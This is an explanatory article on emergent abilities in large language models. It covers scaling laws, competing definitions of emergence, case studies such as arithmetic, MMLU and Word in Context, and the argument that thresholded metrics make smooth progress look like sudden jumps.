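# Emergent abilities and the prediction of AI capabilities from scale

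## What does it mean for an ability to emerge with scale?

An emergent ability is something that a large language model can do and that smaller models of the same kind cannot. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by training them with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more text and more computation. The models' average error at predicting text has fallen along a smooth curve that simple formulas describe well. But scores on particular tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, have sometimes stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply.

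Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the pattern its usual definition. A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the steepness comes mainly from how researchers score the tasks. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "emergent", which different authors use for quite different things.

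### Pretraining and the loss curve

Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model. Developers collect a very large amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that does come next slightly more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The network isn't taught arithmetic separately at this stage, so any skill at arithmetic it acquires comes from predicting text that contains sums.

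Training reduces an error called the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, measured in nats. An average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 on the correct token.

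Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss changes with scale. They trained Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, as long as the other quantities were not limiting it. The exponents were small, at about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. With these exponents, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute multiplies it by about 0.89.

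A pure power law heads towards zero, which no real loss can do, because text is never fully predictable. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) therefore applies the power law only to the part of the loss above a fixed floor. In terms of parameters this gives

L(N) = L_inf + (N/c)^(-a)

where N is the number of parameters, L_inf is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have, a sets how fast the remainder shrinks, and c is the model size at which the remainder equals one nat.

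*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports real constants from a study that trained over 400 models at DeepMind. Its formula gives the loss for N parameters and D training tokens: L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. They interpret the floor of 1.69 as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor. With unlimited text, the data term would vanish and the formula would reduce to the one above, with c at roughly 47 million parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters would then have a loss of 2.04, one with 10 billion 1.85, and one with 100 billion 1.76. Each tenfold increase in parameters divides the excess over the floor by about 2.2, so the loss falls by 0.19 nats in the first step and 0.09 in the next.

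Loss also depends on the amount of training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. "Scale" is therefore ambiguous, since ranking models by parameters can give a different order from ranking them by loss.

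These fits describe the measured range better than they determine the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the same two-variable formula to 245 data points from the Chinchilla work and arrives at a floor of 1.82, which is higher than the loss that the 2022 constants give for a 100-billion-parameter model with unlimited text. It also reports that more flexible statistical fits do better than the formula. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no agreed explanation of why cross-entropy follows a power law at all.

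### Tasks and how researchers score them

Most people care less about a language model's loss than about whether it can answer questions, translate or write programs. Researchers call these downstream tasks, to distinguish them from the text prediction that the model was trained on. A common way to test a model on a downstream task is few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one into the input, without changing the model's parameters.

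Four metrics recur in the dispute. Exact match gives 1 if the model's output is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a seven-digit sum with one wrong digit scores the same as gibberish. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Both are thresholded metrics. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which is the negative of the loss on that answer. The Brier score takes each option's probability, subtracts 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is not, squares the differences and adds them up. It ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Log-likelihood and the Brier score are continuous metrics, so even small changes in the probabilities affect the score.

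A hypothetical example shows how far the scores can diverge. Three models of increasing size answer the same question, which has four options. The table gives the probabilities for two of the options, and each model splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two.

| Model size | Probability on the correct option | Highest probability on a wrong option | Multiple-choice grade | Log-likelihood | Brier score |
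|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0 | −1.51 | 0.83 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0 | −1.14 | 0.64 |
| 100 billion | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.50 |

The probabilities improve at both steps. The multiple-choice grade registers nothing at the first step and everything at the second.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The debate started with *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The paper described large models as an odd combination, in that their loss on a broad range of text is predictable but their specific abilities are not. Predictable loss encourages investment, because a developer can work out what resources a given loss will require before spending the money. But the developer cannot say in advance what the finished model will be able to do, including harmful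 things.

Their main example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's family of models from 2020. Every version below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a family of Google models for writing programs, the share of problems solved rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. It had risen very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

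These cases vary in strength. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the addition curve is a line between two models that differ in size by more than a factor of thirteen. The shape of the curve between them is unknown. Performance on the programming task doubled, but it started low and remained low.

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to forecasting weather and climate, where a daily temperature is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any single task makes up a tiny fraction of what a model might output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves. For example, if one token in a million of ordinary text is the answer to a three-digit sum, cutting the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to zero would lower the overall loss by 0.000005 nats, far too little to see on a scaling curve.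 This explains how a smooth average could hide a jump, but it gives no reason to expect a jump on any particular task. Ganguli and colleagues say it is unclear when or why abrupt changes happen.

They also point out that a language model accepts any text as input, so some of its abilities remain unknown until somebody happens to try the right prompt. This source of surprise has nothing to do with the shape of a curve.

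### Competing definitions

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the word "emergence" to G. H. Lewes in 1877, and its modern scientific sense to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson held that one cannot understand a large aggregate of particles by extrapolating from the properties of a few, and that new properties appear at each level of complexity. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) brought the idea to machine learning, defining emergence as any qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale. He reserves the term "phase transition" for sharp changes, such as the nuclear reaction that starts when enough uranium is packed together. The division of labour in a growing society also counts as emergent under his definition, although it spreads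 gradually.

Wei and colleagues narrow Steinhardt's definition, calling an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from small models, and that performance stays near random until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above random. This version became the standard one, and the October 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives it in nearly the same terms.

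The additions to that definition matter because "absent in small models, present in large ones" alone covers any skill that starts at chance and improves, however gradually. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad survey of open problems, concludes that abrupt improvement is necessary but not sufficient for emergence as the term is currently used, and calls for a tighter definition.

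The word "smaller" in the definition is also a problem, because an ability can be emergent in one family of models and already present in a smaller model from another, perhaps because of better training data. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, performed near chance while a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than chance. One response is to define emergence by pretraining loss instead of size, as Du and colleagues do in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024).

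BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, uses two numerical indicators instead of a verbal definition. Linearity measures steady improvement with scale, and breakthroughness measures sudden improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues, who call breakthroughness an emergence score, give its formula as the difference between a model family's highest and lowest scores, divided by the square root of the median squared difference between the scores of models adjacent in size. The result is negative if the highest-scoring model is smaller than the lowest-scoring one.

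Five models that score 1, 15, 30, 45 and 60 have a range of 59 and a typical step of 15, and dividing the range by the step gives about 3.9. Five that score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 60 have the same range but a typical step of 1, which gives 59. The measure is easy to compute but sensitive to which models are included. If someone trained two more models between those scoring 3 and 60, and they scored 20 and 40, the second family's figure would drop from 59 to about 4.9, though the original five had not changed. A high value can therefore reflect a gap in the data. Schaeffer and colleagues treat it only as a hint and check it against hand-labelled cases.

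"Emergent" is also used much more loosely, for anything a model learned without being programmed or directly trained to do it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find the word applied to numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning, among others. In this sense, almost everything interesting about a language model is emergent. Rogers and Luccioni, in their position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023), also record the opposite usage, in which an emergent property is one the model learned from its pretraining data. They remark that this seems to describe the expected outcome of successful training.

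Krakauer and colleagues think that most of these usages miss the point. They argue that in complexity science, a system shows emergence when it reorganises so that a simpler, higher-level description is enough to predict its behaviour. One can predict a fluid's behaviour from its pressure and mass without tracking the molecules, and emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. For a language model, they would reserve the word for cases where successful performance comes with new, compressed representations inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar test, and concede that researchers have not applied it to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) takes a middle position. It requires the model to have learned some structure that raises its performance on several tasks together, so a sudden gain on one narrow task is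 not enough.

The definitions differ most usefully in whether they require a jump and whether they require surprise.

| Definition | Requires a sharp change? | Requires unpredictability? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | No | Yes, from the parts alone |
| Steinhardt | No | No, though he expects it often |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes, in the threshold pattern | Yes |
| BIG-Bench breakthroughness | Yes | No |
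| Learned, not programmed | No | No |
| Krakauer and colleagues | No | No |

Krakauer and colleagues raise a fair objection about scientific vocabulary, but it doesn't lessen the practical worry. A developer who wants to know what the next model will do cares about sudden or unexpected changes in ability, whether or not they are called emergent.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer and colleagues identify the two properties that make emergent abilities interesting. The first is sharpness, meaning that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and the second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody can foresee the scale at which this happens. Discussions often treat the two as one. Wei and colleagues encourage this when they write that emergent abilities are absent in small models and "thus" cannot be predicted from them, an inference that does not hold in general.

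The invented question in the earlier table is a sharp change that a forecaster could predict. Its grade goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. But subtract the highest wrong-option probability from the probability on the correct option, and the margin runs −0.14, −0.02, +0.10, rising by 0.12 each time. Someone who had only the two smaller models could extend that line and forecast that the third would answer correctly, even though neither of the smaller ones did. Someone who had only the grades, 0 and 0, would have nothing to extend. Whether a jump is predictable depends on what the forecaster measures. (Real margins need not move in equal steps, of course.)

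Suppose that a family of models scores 10%, 20% and 30% at three successive tenfold increases in size, then 27% and 24% at the next two. The curve has no jump, since no step is larger than the ones before it, but a forecast that extended the early trend would have predicted 40% and 50%, which is 13 and then 26 points too high. Wei and colleagues note a milder possibility of this kind, that an ability might emerge and then level off. An ability can also grow very gradually and still surprise everyone if nobody tests for it, as with Ganguli and colleagues' untried prompts.

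An ability can improve gradually with scale and still be hard to predict. Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy on six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps. It improved even among small models whose exact-match or accuracy scores were flat, so there was some progress on those tasks before the scores rose. But they also reported that this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

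Schaeffer and colleagues tend to use "smooth, continuous, predictable" together. A smooth curve does make forecasting easier, but forecasting task performance also requires that the curve keep its shape beyond the largest model tested, and that the forecaster know what value of the smooth quantity corresponds to success on the task. Jason Wei's later reply, as Rogers and Luccioni report it, no longer emphasizes sharpness and treats predictability as a matter of degree. He argues that for some tasks one can extrapolate a large model's performance from models a thousand times smaller, while for others a model half the size is not enough.

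## Which abilities were said to emerge, and what became of the claims?

For their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues gathered results that others had published, without training new models, and picked out those that fit their definition of an emergent ability. For each ability, they list the smallest model that showed it, along with the model's number of parameters and its training compute in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations in the training run). The list covers tasks given by few-shot prompting and methods, such as having a model write out its reasoning, that improve the answers of large models but not small ones.

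Two of the authors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classed 58 as improving smoothly and 67 as emergent. GPT-3 or LaMDA could already do 25 of the emergent tasks, and the other 42 needed PaLM. No model beat chance on another 45. Results on the remaining 40 were too noisy, unrelated to model size, or hard to classify for some other reason. The two set no numerical cutoff for "near random" and called a task emergent only if they both agreed. They found no clear pattern in the kinds of task that emerge, and a relatively low share of arithmetic tasks were emergent, although arithmetic is the best-known example.

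Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability first appears can change. Later reductions in a threshold are therefore consistent with their paper, but they make the catalogue's numbers a poor guide to the scale an ability requires.

### Arithmetic

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports results on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind and only exact answers counted as correct. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time, and every other kind less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model solved all the two-digit additions, 94% of three-digit subtractions, about 25% of four-digit problems and 9 to 10% of five-digit ones. Memorised answers probably don't explain this. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for the three-digit test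 problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The larger model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1.

The catalogue lists three-digit arithmetic as emerging at 13 billion parameters and 2.3×10^22 FLOP, and four- and five-digit arithmetic at 175 billion and 3.1×10^23. The lower threshold depends on a lenient reading of "above random". The 13-billion-parameter model got only 8% of three-digit additions right, which counts as well above random because a blind guess is almost never correct. If the bar were 50%, the threshold would fall somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a range in which no model was tested. LaMDA began to succeed on a similar set of problems only at 68 billion parameters, with about five times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter model.

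Training a model on the task lowers the scale needed much further. In one entry in the catalogue, researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on a particular task) to write out the intermediate steps of a sum. This "scratchpad" helped with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters, trained with 9×10^19 FLOP, about 1/3,500 of the compute used to train the largest GPT-3. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt, but it shows how much a threshold depends on training. Schaeffer and colleagues separately argue that exact-match scoring produces most of the steepness in the GPT-3 curve.

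### Exam questions and truthfulness

The catalogue of emergent abilities includes above-chance scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, for GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, Gopher at 280 billion and Chinchilla at 70 billion. Each was trained with between 3×10^23 and 5×10^23 FLOP. Models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer in the same families did no better than guessing on average. Wei and colleagues called the result striking because it could mean that a model must pass this scale to answer knowledge questions on many subjects, unless it can look up information.

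The data were consistent with that reading but too sparse to establish it. Gopher and Chinchilla each have a version with about 7 billion parameters and then none until the largest model, so the rise could have begun anywhere in a fortyfold gap for Gopher or a tenfold gap for Chinchilla. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although models close to LLaMA's size in the earlier families had scored at about chance level.

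Berti and colleagues describe similar results from a larger sample, a 2025 re-analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 public models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Scores changed continuously with size, and the gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence against a single threshold for all models, but weaker evidence against jumps within a family of models, since pooling families that jump at different sizes would also give a gradual curve.

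TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Its creators chose the questions to make GPT-3 fail, and no size of GPT-3 did better than chance, so its flat curve is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Gopher's smaller versions were also at chance, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20% above chance. The claim of emergence therefore rests on one model, forty times larger than the next one down. Wei and colleagues placed the BIG-Bench version of TruthfulQA among the tasks on which models beat chance but scores do not follow scale. Their catalogue therefore lists nominally the same benchmark as both emergent and not emergent. Differences in format or model family could explain this, but nobody has shown which matters, and the jump in Gopher remains unexplained.

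### Word in Context

Word in Context (WiC) tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-3 scored 48.6% with one example in the prompt. Wei and colleagues report that its score of about 55% with more examples did not come from scale and did not hold up on the official test set.

OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture or the training objective. GPT-3 processes text from left to right and predicts each token from those before it, so it can't take the second sentence into account while processing the first. A bidirectional model uses the text on both sides of every word, and typically learns by restoring passages that its developers have deleted or corrupted. The GPT-3 team suggested training a bidirectional model of comparable size.

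Scaling up a left-to-right model was eventually enough to raise performance on WiC well above chance, without the change of architecture that OpenAI's researchers had proposed. Their suggestion was reasonable, and the evidence favoured it for a while, as DeepMind's Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, also stayed at chance with 5.6×10^23 FLOP. But Google's PaLM, which reads left to right too, made a large gain when scaled from 62 billion parameters and 2.9×10^23 FLOP to 540 billion parameters and 2.5×10^24 FLOP.

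The architecture may still have mattered. *Connect-the-Dots* (2021) reports that RoBERTa-Large, a bidirectional model, beat the 3-billion-parameter T5 on WiC by 3.8 points after fine-tuning on the task with extra dictionary examples. RoBERTa-Large has roughly 330 million parameters, about a ninth as many as that T5 and less than a thousandth as many as PaLM. It differs from PaLM in both architecture and fine-tuning, so the result can't separate their effects, but it does show that the task never required an enormous model.

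Parameter count also does not separate success from failure on WiC. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports results for a left-to-right model almost as large as PaLM. The model scored 48.6% with no examples, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several. With one example, the setting in which GPT-3 had failed, it was still at about chance. The difference from PaLM may be due to training compute, the data or the wording of the prompt.

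By 2026, much smaller models were beating chance. For *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) built a new set of 1,185 pairs by roughly the original method, because models may have seen the original answers in training. When asked for a direct answer, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 60% and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 59%. A Llama of the same size that the company DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1 scored 70%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 75%. On a set this large, random guessing would score within about 3 points of 50% nineteen times in twenty, so even 59% is clearly above chance. None of these models is newer than early 2025, so the scores probably understate what small models can do now.

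The task is still not easy. In *SemBench*, Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on the original English WiC, and the best scored about 70%. Each model wrote a dictionary definition for each use of the word, and a separate program counted the two uses as having the same meaning if the definitions were similar enough, so a poor similarity cutoff could also lower a model's score.

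Part of the remaining difficulty is that WiC never specifies how fine a distinction counts as a different meaning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "club" as a social or sporting association and as a body that takes decisions, which the benchmark counts as one meaning but a model may treat as two. When the researchers supplied a list of possible senses, the average score of their six models rose from 68% to 72% on the new set, and from 75% to 81% on another set with coarser distinctions.

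Reviewers also checked 140 of the models' answers that had been marked wrong on the new set, and judged the model to be right in 76 of them. The true share may be lower, because most items had only one reviewer, who had read the model's explanation before judging it. But a score of 75% on such a test can't mean that the model misunderstood a quarter of the words. The vagueness of the question may also have contributed to GPT-3's failure, though nobody has tested this on GPT-3.

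### Methods that help only large models

Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model worked examples that include the reasoning, so that it writes out its own steps before answering. On maths word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only in LaMDA models with at least about 68 billion parameters, a size that took about 1.3×10^23 FLOP to train. Instruction fine-tuning trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can do a new task from a description alone. In the first experiments, at Google, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. It began to help at 68 billion parameters, again at about 10^23 FLOP of training.

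Researchers almost immediately got instruction fine-tuning to work in models below the reported size limit. Wei and colleagues themselves cite Sanh and colleagues, who obtained similar behaviour with an 11-billion-parameter T5. T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another writes the answer, and such models usually gain more from fine-tuning than models like GPT-3. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. Human raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to much larger models on a broad set of uses.

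Chain-of-thought prompting now helps some small models too, though not on every task. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, asking the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to explain itself first raised its score from 75% to 84% on the coarser word-meaning set, when it also had the list of senses. On the finer set without a list, the same request lowered its score from 59% to 56%. A possible reason is that a model asked to explain itself dwells on small differences between the two sentences and then treats them as differences of meaning. Size alone, then, does not settle whether the method helps. (How far prompting and instruction tuning account for emergent abilities in general is a separate dispute.)

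### The effect of data and training

The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although it was trained with less compute. It used 2.9×10^23 FLOP, against 3.1×10^23 for the largest GPT-3 and 5.5×10^23 for the largest LaMDA, so something other than scale must have made the difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from training text with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from splitting numbers into single digits. They add that nobody has tested these differences one at a time, because each test would mean training another large model.

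Better data did not remove the need for scale. A model needed both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters to succeed at a BIG-Bench task that asks questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues also mention an experiment in which the threshold depended only on data. It held model size and compute fixed and varied how often certain examples occurred in the training text, and the models learned a grammatical rule only once those examples were frequent enough.

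Changing the training objective can also take very little compute. Tay and colleagues briefly continued pretraining an existing model on a mixture of tasks in which it had to restore missing text, and the model then scored above chance on several BIG-Bench tasks that had looked emergent. The title of their paper gives the extra compute as 0.1%, which is tiny compared with the tenfold and hundredfold gaps between models in the catalogue. A measured threshold is therefore best read as an upper limit on the scale an ability needs.

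### A later claim: Korean dates and zodiac signs

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, reported a new jump and then questioned it. Their benchmark has 100 questions, which a program generates along with step-by-step solutions. Half are about dates. In a typical one, someone says on Korea's National Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar calendar date three days after that birthday. The other half ask for a person's zodiac animal, which the model must infer from hints about age in a conversation.

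They tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o also graded the answers and marked the first step at which each went wrong. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer answered no questions correctly. As training compute increased, average scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply between the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 3.5, which averaged 1%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which averaged 8%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 45%.

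Son and colleagues put the threshold at 2×10^25 FLOP. Their own method estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained on 18 trillion tokens, that gives 1.5×10^24 FLOP, so the published figure appears to be more than ten times too high.

Son and colleagues attribute the jump to accumulated errors. A zodiac question can take seven steps, and a model that gets one step wrong usually gets the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, it gets all seven right less than 1% of the time. At 70% per step, it gets all seven right 8% of the time, and at 90%, 48% of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden gain in final answers. To test this, they fitted a straight line to the weaker models' scores at each step and used it to predict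 the scores of the five best models. The predictions were close at every step except the last. The last zodiac step is a simple division, so they doubt that it involves a new ability, and they expect that splitting the problems further would leave only gradual trends.

The step scores support only part of this. EXAONE 3.5 reached the last step without an error on 11 of its 50 zodiac questions and got one of them right. GPT-4o did so on 16 and got all 16 right. The date questions end with a conversion from the solar to the lunar calendar. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached that step without an error on 15 questions and got 2 right, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 24 and got 17 right. Earlier errors therefore can't explain these differences. Some models seem to have had particular trouble with the last step, or the grader may have assigned wrong answers to the last step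 when it could not find the mistake. There are too few questions to tell which explanation is right.

| Ability or method | Claimed threshold | Later finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters, 2.3×10^22 FLOP | Writing out steps helps fine-tuned models with eight-digit sums from 40 million parameters; exact-match scoring steepens the GPT-3 curve | Threshold moved; steepness partly an artifact of scoring |
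| MMLU | 70 to 280 billion parameters, 3–5×10^23 FLOP | LLaMA passes GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters | Threshold moved |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher, 280 billion parameters, 5×10^23 FLOP | No link with scale in the BIG-Bench version; no sharp transition across 1,186 public models | Still unexplained |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion parameters, 2.5×10^24 FLOP | Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters score 59 to 70% on a similar test; many apparent errors are disputes about labels | Threshold moved |
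| Chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA, 68 billion parameters, 1.3×10^23 FLOP | Helps an 8-billion-parameter model on some word-meaning tests and not on others | Threshold moved, depending on the task |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 68 billion parameters, 1.3×10^23 FLOP | Works in an 11-billion-parameter T5 and, with human feedback, in a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT | Threshold moved |
| Korean multi-step reasoning | 2×10^25 FLOP as published, about 1.5×10^24 by the paper's formula | Gradual gains on the earlier steps; some models fail mainly at the last | Partly an artifact of scoring; last step still unexplained |

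## Can the choice of metric make gradual progress look like a jump?

Son and colleagues attributed the jump on their Korean questions to errors that accumulate over several steps. The same idea is central to the metric-artifact argument that most reported jumps come from applying thresholded metrics to models that improve smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for this argument at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They add that small test sets make weak models appear to have no ability at all. The mathematics is simple, but it is harder to determine how much of the published evidence the argument explains.

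### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose that the models in a family get steadily better at predicting the tokens of correct answers. As an illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss on each token follow a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

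This rises smoothly towards 1. The formula leaves out the floor that a loss curve for ordinary text needs. That is reasonable for arithmetic, because the question fully determines the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues say their argument requires only smooth improvement, not this particular formula.

Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the grader gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, then

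accuracy ≈ p^L

If we count wrong tokens instead, the expected number is L(1 − p). This falls linearly as p rises, while accuracy depends on p^L.

The table works this through for answers of 5 and 20 tokens. The sizes assume α = −0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Parameters, in multiples of c | Probability per token (p) | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Accuracy, 20 tokens |
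|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 | 0.0001% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 | 0.08% |
| 90 | 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 1,100 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 | 54% |

On the 20-token task, the two smaller models look incapable and the two larger ones seem to have acquired a skill. Measured by the number of wrong tokens, though, most of the progress had already happened in the smaller models. The rise also comes at a higher p when answers are longer. Half of the 5-token answers are right once p reaches 0.87, but 20-token answers don't reach that rate until p is 0.97.

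The metric produces a steep rise in the table, not a discontinuity, because p^L is a smooth function. The rise looks like a jump when there are few models and the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

### Cutoffs and the spread of difficulty

The power L can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is a single option, so there the argument relies on the cutoff. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form, in which each model has an unobserved continuous score and the benchmark reports only how often that score exceeds a threshold.

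The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the analogy of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory. The athlete jumps a little higher each month, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly.

How abruptly the success rate rises depends on how much the jumps vary. If the athlete's average jump rises from 0.94 to 1.06 metres and individual jumps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the success rate rises from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, it rises only from 42% to 58%. Similarly, a cutoff always makes a single question flip from wrong to right, but a benchmark's average over hundreds of questions jumps only if many of them flip at about the same scale. A test that mixes easy and hard questions should show a gradual curve even under multiple-choice accuracy, so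 the cutoff explains a benchmark-wide jump only if the questions are similar in difficulty.

### Why small models seem to score zero

A 100-question test can only measure accuracy in steps of 1%. Suppose a small model gets each token right with probability p = 0.3, and each answer is 5 tokens long. Its true accuracy is 0.24%, so it has a 78% chance of getting all 100 questions wrong, and a plot would show it at zero. On 10,000 questions it would get about 24 right. Scoring individual tokens takes far fewer questions, since 100 answers contain 500 tokens and the model should get about 150 of them right.

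Thresholded metrics therefore make weak models harder to study, because they push true performance towards zero and more questions are then needed to tell it from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often test too few large models, which leaves few data points along the rise.

### Scoring GPT-3's arithmetic again

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on models they could query themselves. They used the four sizes from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT family that OpenAI offered in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two 2-digit numbers and to add two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

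Under exact-match accuracy, the models showed the familiar sharp rise on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved gradually with model size. Because the outputs were the same, the difference between the curves could only come from the metric.

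They then kept exact match as the metric but generated many more test problems. Every model, including the smallest, did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

Berti and colleagues aren't convinced by the metric-artifact argument. They point out that the plot with the extra test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look less steep, and that the rise is still there on an ordinary axis. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument, which predicts such a rise in accuracy. The extra data show only that the small models had some ability.

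The gap in model sizes is a more serious limitation, and it is even wider here than in the original GPT-3 results. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and most of the rise in accuracy happens between them.

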